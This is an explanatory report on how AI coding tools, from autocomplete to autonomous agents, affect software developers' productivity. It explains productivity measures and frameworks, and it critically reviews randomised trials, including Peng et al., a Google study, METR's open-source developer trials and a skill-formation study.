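# How AI Coding Tools Affect Software Developers' Work and Productivity

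## How software work is done, and what counts as productivity

AI coding tools are programs that write, edit, test and explain source code in response to a developer's typing or written instructions. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Developers began using them widely in 2022, and the tools have since progressed from completing lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. Employers buy them mainly to raise productivity. People disagreed about what productivity means in software work well before the tools arrived, and the definition a study uses determines much of what it can find about them.

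### From issue to release

Suppose a customer complains that an online shop rejects discount codes typed in lower-case letters. Someone on the team writes this up as an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of tasks and faults, and a developer takes it on. She creates a branch, a separate version of the code that she can change without affecting anyone else's work. She finds the few lines that compare the customer's discount code with the stored one, changes them, and adds a test, a small program that enters a lower-case code and checks that the discount applies.

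She saves the work as a commit, a set of changes that has a description and can be undone. GitHub, whose website many software teams use to coordinate projects, advises putting one complete change in each commit, so that a developer can later undo it without losing other work. When the branch is ready, she opens a pull request, which proposes the change to her colleagues before it enters the project's main code. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists what a reviewer finds there, including the description and discussion, the commits, automated test results, and a comparison of the old and new files.

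A colleague then reviews the change, and might remember that the shop once ran two promotions, "SAVE10" and "save10", which the fix would now treat as the same code. The developer adds a commit to deal with that, the colleague approves, and the developer merges the pull request, which automatically closes the linked issue.

The customer still has the old shop. At some point the team packages the main code, including everyone else's merged changes, as a numbered version called a release. GitHub's *About releases* describes a release as ready for a wider audience to download and use. Lines of code make up commits, commits make up pull requests, and pull requests make up releases. A researcher can count any of these, and one count can rise without the others. Developers might write more code, for example, without releasing more software.

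### Four kinds of tool

AI coding tools began as autocomplete. GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021 and opened it to all individual developers in June 2022 for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). Copilot suggests the next line, or a whole function or test, as the developer types. She still decides what to write and where, and accepts, alters or ignores each suggestion.

Chat arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer describes a problem, such as an error message or a function she does not understand, reads the answer, and copies any useful code into the project by hand. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, date the next step to September 2023, when Copilot and the code editor Cursor put chat inside the editor and gave it direct access to the project's files.

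From early 2025, developers could also hand over the editing to interactive agents, which Demirer and colleagues call "sync agents". Such an agent takes a description of a task, searches the project, changes several files, runs the tests and revises its work when they fail. The developer watches, approves or rejects the changes, and remains responsible for merging them into the project. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex all work this way.

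An autonomous agent works without supervision. GitHub released one in May 2025 (GitHub, 2025). To fix the faulty discount codes, the developer would assign the issue to Copilot as she would to a colleague. The agent works in the background on a cloud computer, where it makes and tests the change, opens a pull request and tags her for review. At launch, GitHub recommended it for tasks of low to medium complexity in projects that already had good tests. The developer's own work is reduced to describing what she wants and judging the result.

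The last two kinds overlap, because Codex and Claude Code can be used either way. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference more to the size of the task and the degree of supervision than to the technology. So if a study names only the product, readers can't tell how the developers in the study used it.

Agents also strain workflows designed for the pace of human work. At Anthropic, the number of merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, and the company replaced its version-control system, the software that stores and tracks every change, to keep up (Anthropic, 2026). Code review is under the same strain. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how one team uses agents to look for bugs in each pull request and other agents to check the findings. A classifier then decides, based on risk, whether the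 change needs approval from two people, one, or none, though some parts of the code always require a person's approval.

Wang distinguishes two purposes of code review, catching faults before users encounter them and spreading knowledge of the code through the team. AI reviewers can do much of the work of catching faults. It is harder to say whether knowledge still spreads when fewer people read each other's code, and a count of merged changes would not reveal any loss.

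### Output per unit of input

Economists mean something fairly narrow by productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines it as a comparison of the quantity of goods and services produced with the quantity of inputs that went into them. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity sets output against all the inputs together, including equipment, energy and purchased services. In growth rates, roughly:

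growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − the sum, over all inputs, of (share of costs × growth in that input)

The distinction between labour productivity and total factor productivity matters for tools priced by use. Suppose a firm's developers produce 10% more in the same hours, while the firm doubles its use of AI services that had made up 5% of its costs. Labour productivity has risen by 10%, but total factor productivity has risen by only about 5%, because the 100% increase in AI use, weighted by its 5% share of costs, subtracts 5 percentage points. Most studies of developers measure something closer to labour productivity and leave out the cost of the tool.

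Programmers' productivity is hard to measure because their output, unlike their hours, is hard to count. *Defining Productivity*, a textbook chapter on measuring programmers' work, starts from the premise that units of software are not alike, so a ten-line repair may be worth more or less than a thousand-line feature. Much of the work, such as reading, meetings and helping a stuck colleague, leaves little trace in the code. Effects arrive late, as when a hasty design decision raises the number of faults six months later. One developer's output also depends on what the rest of the team is doing.

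In most industries, prices help with the first of these problems because statisticians can add up unlike goods by what buyers pay for them. But firms write a great deal of software for their own use and never sell it. The US national accounts value such software at the sum of its production costs, mainly pay, as Fleming (2024) explains in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, confirms that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, still uses this approach.

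If the same staff, at the same cost, wrote twice as much useful software, its value in current dollars would not change. The gain could appear only through the price index used to convert spending into real output, and statisticians have to build an estimate of productivity into that index themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government and non-profit bodies out of its business productivity figures for a related reason. Estimates of their output are based mainly on labour costs, so they tend to imply little or no productivity growth, whatever the actual change.

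Researchers who study developers rely on proxies, countable things that stand in for output. *Defining Productivity* describes how each of the usual proxies can be inflated. Developers can raise lines of code by writing longer code, commits by saving trivial changes, and merged pull requests by splitting work into smaller pieces. They can also close bug reports without fixing the bugs. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Counting lines of code can also make an improvement look like negative output. When Apple used this measure in the early 1980s, the programmer Bill Atkinson once reported −2,000 lines for his work on the QuickDraw graphics library, because he had replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster method.

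### The five dimensions of SPACE

Because of this difficulty, *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a framework of five dimensions instead of a single number. The dimensions' initials spell SPACE.

**Satisfaction and well-being** covers how fulfilled developers feel and how healthy they are. A team can survey its members on whether they would recommend the team. But people in some cultures give higher ratings than people in others, so a difference between offices in two countries may not reflect how satisfied their developers are. Staff retention is an even worse measure, because people also stay or leave over pay, promotion or a partner's job.

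**Performance** means the outcome of the work, that is, whether the code reliably does what it should. The absence of bugs is one measure, but a bug-free feature can still be useless to customers. A developer whose manager gives her unimportant work will look ineffective however well she does it.

**Activity** is a count of actions or outputs, such as commits or pull requests. A rise may reflect better tools or long evenings spent forcing a release through bad systems, and the count is the same in both cases.

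**Communication and collaboration** concerns how people share information and combine their work. One measure is how long a team takes to integrate a finished change. A short time can mean that colleagues respond promptly, or that nobody read the change carefully. A team that keeps every review open for a day so that all members can look will seem slow by this measure.

**Efficiency and flow** is the ability to make progress with few interruptions or delays. Firms often measure it by hours of uninterrupted focus. A developer can increase those hours by ignoring colleagues who need an answer from her, but this delays their work.

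Forsgren and colleagues recommend measures from at least three dimensions, including at least one measure of people's own perceptions. Counting commits, pull requests and coding time isn't enough, because all three measure activity. Forsgren and colleagues also want measures that can conflict, so that a team can see when it is improving one at the expense of another. Perceptions also need checking, because the speed developers report can differ from the speed researchers measure. This difference is known as the perception gap.

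SPACE predates AI coding tools. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that neither it nor the other common frameworks were designed with AI assistants in mind, and they propose tracking additional factors. One is how easily colleagues can review the code. Two others are whether developers keep building technical expertise and whether they still feel that the work is theirs. Both develop over years, so activity data from the first months with a new tool will miss them.

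### One developer, one team, several verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Five developers each work 160 hours and merge 10 pull requests a month. One of them starts using an agent, and her merged pull requests rise by 30%, to 13. She also works 16 extra hours in the evenings to direct the agent and check its output, and her self-rated exhaustion rises from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

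Her colleagues used to spend an hour reviewing each of her pull requests. The new ones are longer and less familiar, and take two hours each. Total review time has risen from 10 hours a month to 26. If a colleague still needs 16 hours to produce one merged pull request, the extra 16 hours of review mean that her colleagues produce one fewer each month.

| Measure, per month | Before | After | Change |
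|---|---|---|---|
| Her merged pull requests | 10 | 13 | +30% |
| Her merged pull requests per 100 hours | 6.25 | 7.39 | +18% |
| Colleagues' hours reviewing her work | 10 | 26 | +160% |
| The team's merged pull requests | 50 | 52 | +4% |
| The team's merged pull requests per 100 hours | 6.25 | 6.37 | +2% |
| Her exhaustion, from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | worse |

Measured by activity, she clearly succeeded. Measured per hour, as an economist would do it, her gain is more than a third smaller. The team as a whole gained very little, and if each review took about four and a half hours instead of two, it would merge no more than it did before. The month was a failure for satisfaction and well-being, and if she burns out and leaves, the small gain in output will not have been worth it.

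The table includes no measure of performance, so it doesn't show whether the 13 pull requests contain an important feature or a fault that will take up a week of the team's time in the spring. If the agent had produced short, well-tested changes that colleagues could check in half an hour each, reviews would have taken 6.5 hours instead of 10, and the team would have gained more than she did.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a tool

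The invented case rests on the assumption that the agent caused the change, but a developer may merge more because a deadline is near or because she has learned her way around the project. The treatment effect is the difference between an outcome with the tool and the same outcome without it. No one can observe the same developer doing the same work at the same moment in both conditions, so researchers have to estimate the outcome they did not observe.

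A randomised trial decides by chance which developers get the tool, or which tasks a developer may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the groups with and without the tool will on average be alike in skill, enthusiasm and everything else, so the tool is the most likely explanation for a large difference between them. Random assignment protects against a selection effect, the distortion that arises when the people or tasks under study differ systematically from those left out. For instance, keen developers tend to try new tools early and might have outperformed others even without them.

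Researchers who run a randomized trial still have to choose whether to measure each developer's output or the whole team's. Suppose they gave the agent to one randomly chosen member of each of many teams like the invented one. The developers with the agent would merge 13 pull requests each, while their colleagues would average 9.75 because of the extra reviews. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of a third, although the teams' total output had risen by only 4%. Randomly assigning whole teams would avoid this error but require far more developers.

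Often no one has randomly assigned developers to use a tool, and researchers have only telemetry, the automatic records of tool use and work events such as commits and reviews. The simplest analysis compares developers before and after they adopt a tool, but it is weak because it mixes the tool's effect with everything else that changed in the meantime. It helps to add a control group and compare the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters go from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while similar developers without the tool go from 10 to 12 over the same period, the estimated effect is two pull requests a month, (14 − 10) − (12 − 10), rather than four.

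*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) uses this method to follow 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents appeared in their work, with 228 developers from projects without agent activity as the control group. The method is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which no one can fully check. If developers adopt an agent just as they begin a busy period, the estimate of the agent's effect will include changes caused by the busy period.

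Any estimate also depends partly on chance, because the study might have drawn slightly different developers or tasks. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. Suppose 50 developers without a tool take an average of 10 hours on a task, 50 with it take an average of 9, and individual times in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 4 hours. The estimated saving is one hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 2.6 hours. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

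This interval is compatible with a saving of two and a half hours or a small loss, so it doesn't prove that the tool has no effect. With 450 developers in each group and the same averages, the interval would narrow to between about 0.5 and 1.5 hours, which would be strong evidence of some saving. But a larger sample reduces only random error. It doesn't correct a selection effect or make a count of pull requests a measure of useful software.

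## Timed trials on assigned tasks

In the simplest randomised trial, researchers give every developer the same task, let half of them use an AI tool, and time everyone. Researchers have run such trials since 2022, and one of them produced the most widely cited figure about AI coding tools, a 55.8% reduction in the time taken.

### What a common task fixes and what it leaves out

Developers' ordinary tasks can take anywhere from twenty minutes to three weeks, so when people work on different tasks, much of the spread in their times comes from the tasks. Giving everyone the same task removes that part of the spread. In the earlier example, with 50 developers in each group and a standard deviation of 4 hours, the confidence interval for the time saved ran from about −0.6 to 2.6 hours. If assigning the same task halved the standard deviation to 2 hours, the interval would narrow to about 0.2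 to 1.8 hours. Researchers who kept the varied tasks would need four times as many developers to get an interval that narrow.

Assigning everyone the same task also avoids the problem that units of software are not alike. Each developer has to write a program that passes the same tests, so researchers can compare times directly. Nobody can look more productive by choosing easier jobs or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

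Assigned tasks leave out most of a developer's job. The developer who fixed the faulty discount codes knew roughly where in the project to look, and a colleague reviewing her change remembered an old promotion that it would have broken. In a typical assigned task, the participants have never seen the code and no colleague reviews the result. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined the results of many studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. They note that real projects involve coordination, old code and quality checks that laboratory tasks mostly lack. They also found larger gains in laboratories than in companies or open-source projects.

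It is hard to predict whether each omission makes the tool look better or worse. A tool that can explain unfamiliar code helps a newcomer more than someone who has worked on the project for five years, so testing on unfamiliar code probably makes the tool look more useful. Leaving out code review makes the tool look better if its code takes colleagues longer to check, and worse if the code is short and well tested.

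Developers also choose what to work on, and AI changes their choices. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes the gain from AI on tasks people would do without it from the gain on tasks they choose once they have it. It argues that the gain in the value of their work should lie between these two gains.

A trial on an assigned task measures the gain from AI on whichever task the researchers picked. Suppose a developer without AI spends seven hours a day on repairs, which AI cannot speed up, and one hour on prototypes, which she could make four times as fast with AI. A trial would find no gain if it assigned her a repair and a fourfold gain if it assigned her a prototype. With AI, her usual day's work would take 7¼ hours, a gain of about 10%. But because prototypes now take less time, she starts spending four hours a day on them and four on repairs.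 That work would have taken her 20 hours without AI, so she appears to be two and a half times as fast. Her work is not two and a half times as valuable, because she had judged most of the extra prototypes not worth making when each took four times as long.

### Two trials of early tools

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, when it was an autocomplete tool not yet on general sale. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. They hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and randomly chose 45 to use Copilot after watching a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could search the web as usual.

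Participants had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. A web server normally receives requests over the internet and sends back files, but this one only had to read a request as text and produce the right reply, including the right error code if the file was missing or the request made no sense. Participants started with a skeleton program and twelve automated tests, which they could read but not change. They were timed from when they received their copy until they submitted a version that passed all twelve tests. Faster participants earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

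Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Peng and colleagues describe the Copilot group as "55.8% faster", but that figure is the reduction in time. In terms of speed, the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast, with an interval from about 1.3 to 9 times. An interval this wide means that a trial of this size gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

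The comparison also includes only people who finished, which could bias the result. In each group, 35 people completed the task and the survey, so 10 of the 45 with Copilot dropped out, as did 15 of the 50 without it. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the people who finished may have differed. The comparison understates Copilot's benefit if the weakest programmers gave up without it while similar programmers finished with it, and overstates the benefit if people gave up because Copilot confused them. The four slowest finishers, who each took more than five hours, were all in the group without Copilot, but the result holds when the researchers exclude them.

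The task probably suited the tool. A small web server is a common exercise with many public examples, and much of the difficulty lies in remembering the exact format of requests and replies, which autocomplete can supply. Participants did not have to understand an existing system, and the trial did not assess code quality beyond the twelve tests. Peng and colleagues briefly consider what a 55.8% gain would mean for the more than 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical jobs, but very few of those people spend most of their time on tasks like this one. The trial is good evidence that autocomplete could save a lot of time on a small, self-contained and precisely specified program, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

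In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Google researchers Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started with the web-server task and looked for one closer to what Google's engineers regularly do. Participants received ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that recorded a fictional product's messages in Google's internal storage. This required searching Google's code, writing and editing several kinds of file, and getting all the tests to pass.

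In the summer of 2024, 96 full-time Google engineers took part, with 48 in each group. All had been at the company for at least a year and knew C++, the language of the task. The AI group used three features already available across Google: autocomplete, a feature that adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that wrote or changed code from a short description. The control group switched all three off.

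The averages were 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a difference of 16%. Individual times ran from 4 minutes to four and a half hours, even though everyone had the same task. To stop a few very slow people from dominating the result, the researchers analysed the logarithm of each time, which turns differences into proportions. They also adjusted for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI tools. Their best-fitting model gave an effect of −0.24 on the logarithmic scale, or:

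saving in time = 1 − e^(−0.24) ≈ 21%

The 95% confidence interval on that scale runs from −0.51 to 0.03, which means the engineers with AI might have taken anywhere from 40% less time to 3% more.

The difference was statistically significant by the usual standard before the adjustment (p = 0.038) but not after it (p = 0.086). A p-value of 0.038 means that if the tools had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 4% of such trials. By chance, about 44% of the AI group coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and engineers who coded that much took about a third less time in both groups. This gave the AI group a small advantage, which the adjustment removes. Paradis and colleagues, who were evaluating their own company's tools, write that AI "significantly shortened" the work. A safer conclusion is that the tools probably saved some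 time, but the trial was too small to tell how much.

The Google researchers think their estimate is lower than the one from Upwork mainly because Google's engineers are a different and less varied group. That may be right, but the task and the tools also differed, so comparing the two trials can't show how much each difference contributed. Some of the gap may also be chance, since both intervals include time savings between 21% and 40%.

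### Whether other developers can extend the code

Both trials counted the task as complete once the tests passed. Code can pass its tests and still be hard for the next person to change, so a team might lose the time it had saved months later. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in *Echoes of AI* by handing code from one developer to another.

The experiment ran in late 2024 with 151 volunteers, 95% of whom were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of the finished solutions at random and extended it without AI. If the assistants had produced code that was hard to follow, the developers who extended it should have taken longer or written worse code themselves.

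The first phase again showed a gain in speed. The median time was 30.7% lower with AI, and a statistical model put the effect for habitual AI users at 55.9%. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants to use AI, because they worried that people who liked the tools might use them even when told not to. Participants instead worked the way they preferred, and only those who used assistants regularly and thought well of them joined the AI group. Those people may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their speed, so the 30.7% figure is weaker evidence than its closeness to other estimates might suggest.

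In the randomised second phase, inheriting AI-assisted code made no detectable difference to how quickly people extended it or to the quality of what they produced. The researchers judged quality partly by how much of the code the tests exercised, and partly by CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow, such as many layers of nested conditions. Scores appeared slightly better when the original author habitually used AI, but this effect was very uncertain.

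This result counts against the fear that code written with an assistant will be hard for colleagues to maintain, though it doesn't prove that the code is equally easy to maintain. Many participants took breaks, and Borg and colleagues mostly replaced their recorded times with the participants' own estimates, which adds noise and makes a modest difference harder to detect. Because solutions were drawn at random, the developers who received AI-assisted code were comparable to those who received other code, but the random draw did not make the people who had written the solutions comparable. If the AI users in the first phase were already better programmers, their skill could have hidden some damage done by the tools. The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for proficiency in Java, but they relied on participants' ratings of their own proficiency.

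The experiment also involved only one handover of a small application, whereas maintenance problems tend to build up over many changes and several years. The assistants of late 2024 mostly completed code or answered questions in a chat, so the developers had put much of the program together themselves. An agent that writes a whole feature might produce far more code than the feature needs, and Borg and colleagues say researchers should examine this risk next. They also raise the concern that developers who leave the thinking to an assistant may not understand their own work, which they call cognitive debt.

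### What developers learn about an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested for something close to cognitive debt. They recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant beside the editor that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone built two small features with Trio, then took a quiz without AI that asked them to explain concepts, read code and find errors.

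The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its members averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, and the gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Participants who used the assistant therefore learned considerably less and saved little or no time. They weren't much faster partly because some of them spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. Those without it ran into more errors and had to work out the causes, which took time but is a good way to learn a library.

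Participants who had the assistant write the code were the fastest but learned little, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, so the difference does not show that developers can keep their skills by asking better questions. People who want to understand Trio may both ask for explanations and learn more, even if the answers don't help them.

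The quiz also came straight after the task. A developer who used Trio with an assistant every day for a month might well catch up, or might never need to know how Trio works. The loss matters most for someone who will later have to check and repair AI-written code, because finding errors is a large part of that job. A handover experiment would not detect it, because colleagues could find the code easy to extend even if its author couldn't explain it.

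### Comparing a newer model with an older one

Developers now mostly use more capable tools than those in these trials, and comparing them with people who have no AI has become harder. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join a study because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones who gain most from it, in which case a trial without them will tend to understate the gain.

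One way around this is to give everyone AI. In a METR pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model, run as fast as possible.

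A task like this has no fixed end point, because a script can nearly always be made a little faster. The researchers therefore measured how long people with Fable 5 took to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours, which is 45% less time, or roughly 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

It would be a mistake to set that 45% beside the 55.8% from the web-server trial. The people in the earlier control group had no AI, whereas METR's comparison group had a capable model, so the pilot measures only what the newer model adds to the older one. The full effect of Fable 5 on this task would be:

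speed with Fable 5 ÷ speed without AI = (speed with Fable 5 ÷ speed with Opus 4.6) × (speed with Opus 4.6 ÷ speed without AI)

The pilot estimates the first term on the right at 1.8 but doesn't estimate the second. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 doesn't change their speed, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast, and if Opus 4.6 slows them to 80% of their unaided speed, Fable 5 makes them about 1.4 times as fast. A firm deciding whether to pay for a newer model needs only the first term, but measuring how much AI has changed the speed of the work requires both.

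The estimate also depends on the performance target the researchers chose. People usually find the easy improvements to a slow program first, and both models might help with those about equally, so a comparison at an easier target could give a ratio nearer to 1. The ratio doesn't measure how much better the Fable 5 users' scripts were after the full eight hours. METR counted only active human work, so the 4.4 hours would exclude any time a model worked while its user did something else. That is the right measure for an employer whose main cost is people's time, but it could be a poor guide to how soon the script would be ready.

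## Trials in which open-source developers bring their own tasks

Trials on assigned tasks provide little evidence about developers who have worked on the same code for years. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which developers listed work they already planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and its estimates suggested that AI saved time. But so many developers were avoiding work without AI that METR called its own data unreliable.

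### How the early-2025 trial worked

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, which turns Haskell programs into runnable software. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR, the research organization that ran the study, paid the developers $150 an hour.

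Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split larger ones into pieces of about two hours or less. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't split the work more finely once they knew they could use AI.

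The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. On the other tasks they could search the web but couldn't use any AI, including autocomplete. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best available at the time. They used Cursor's interactive agent in 55% of the tasks with AI allowed. Developers recorded their screens and reported how much active time each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

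Becker and colleagues then fitted a model to the logarithms of the times:

log(time) = a + b × (1 with AI allowed, 0 without) + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

change in time = e^b − 1 = +19%

The forecasts make it possible to adjust for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but adjusting for difficulty reduces the increase to 19%. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%.

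### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced them by 20%. A 20% reduction would shorten a task that takes an hour without AI to 48 minutes, but the measured effect would lengthen it to about 71 minutes. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted average reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

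The developers had a reasonable sense of how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. They were mainly wrong about AI's overall effect on their speed, but they had some idea of where it would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

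METR (2025) considers this perception gap a more robust finding than the slowdown, because the confidence interval for the measured effect nearly reaches zero but stays far from the 20% time saving the developers believed in. Its researchers therefore considered making the gap their headline. They kept the slowdown prominent because they trusted their measurement, and because playing it down would mislead people if the researchers themselves were overestimating AI.

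The result relies on developers' reports of time spent, which should be more reliable than their badly mistaken judgments of their speed. To estimate the time AI saved, a developer has to imagine doing the same task without it, while time spent can be measured with a clock. METR also checked the reports against the screen recordings. For the tasks it could check this way, the recordings showed a 25% increase in time spent with AI, and the developers' reports showed 24%.

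### Where the time went

METR's labellers watched 143 hours of recordings and noted what each developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. After the researchers discarded unreliable recordings, 74 tasks remained. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and additional time writing prompts. They were also idle for slightly more of the time.

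*Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), an early analysis of the trial, reports that this breakdown omits many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because shorter videos cost less to label.

Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

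Two of the likely explanations are the size and complexity of the projects and the unreliability of the AI's output. Developers reported that the AI did worse in large, complex code, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes it generated, and more than half said they often had to rework the code heavily. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before he undid everything and wrote the code by hand.

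Two more factors concern what the developers already knew. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well, and some found it very useful on unfamiliar ones. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no information about. In the discount-code example, the colleague's memory of an old promotion is the same kind of knowledge.

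The fifth explanation is overconfidence in the tools. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. They may also have given up some speed to make the work easier, since some found it less effortful with AI and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. METR found the evidence for this mixed.

These explanations are more speculative than the 19% figure, because the trial did not randomly assign developers familiar or unfamiliar tasks and 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups.

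### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism concerned the developers' lack of experience with the tool. More than half had never used Cursor before, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) suggested that the trial mainly measured the time lost to learning it. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier trials had found gains among developers who were no more experienced with their tools than these were. Rush added that heavy users of AI might become worse at working without it. A trial of such users would then find a larger time saving, partly because their unaided work had slowed down.

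The data neither confirm nor rule out a long learning curve. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Critics pointed to one developer with more than 50 hours of experience, who took about 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brings the saving for experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show what happens after hundreds of hours of practice, and Rush agreed that the trial doesn't address this.

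In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the computer scientist Recht (2025) objected to METR's statistics. METR randomly chose which tasks could use AI, but developers did their tasks in any order. A developer might get quicker with a new tool or grow tired after several tasks, so the time for one task can depend on the tasks before it. Recht argued that METR's model wrongly assumes task times are independent, and that its error bars therefore mean little. He would have accepted only the averages and standard deviations for the two groups of tasks.

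The order of tasks biases the estimate only if it differs between the two conditions, for instance if developers did the tasks without AI when they were fresh. Nobody reported doing this, though METR couldn't rule it out. The plain averages that Recht prefers are also less favorable to AI, because they show the unadjusted 34% increase.

Recht has a stronger case on the error bars. One of METR's alternative methods, which allows for chance in the selection of developers as well as tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at +2%, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero. Recht also asked METR to publish its data so that others could run their own checks, and METR has since done so.

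Developers may also have done more work on the tasks with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use it, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). According to Newman, the researchers compared the work by hand and noticed only slightly more tests and comments. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks had smaller slowdowns than the rest, though they should have had larger ones if the extra work explained the slowdown.

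Hourly pay may also have affected the results, since it gave developers no reason to hurry. METR chose it because a bonus for each task might have led developers to split tasks or lower their standards. The rate was the same with and without AI, but developers can get distracted while waiting for AI, and one said he spent these pauses on Twitter. If this happened only because METR was paying for the time, the trial overstates the slowdown, but if it also happens in ordinary work, the lost time is a real effect of the tool.

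These criticisms give reasons to doubt that the slowdown was exactly 19%, or that it would appear elsewhere, but no good reason to think that AI saved these developers much time. METR itself warned against applying the result to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later tools.

### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) describes a second METR trial, which tested later tools. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By this time many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR again randomised each task, but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

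| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, meaning that they took 18% less time with AI, not that they slowed down. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither estimate alone rules out that AI made no difference.

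The move from +19% to −18% suggests that the newer tools helped, but other things also changed between the trials. Six of the original 16 developers didn't return, and those who did had another half-year of practice and brought different tasks. The first trial's results implied that AI should help more on small, new projects, yet the estimate for the new developers is closer to zero than the estimate for the returning ones. The intervals are so wide that this difference may be chance.

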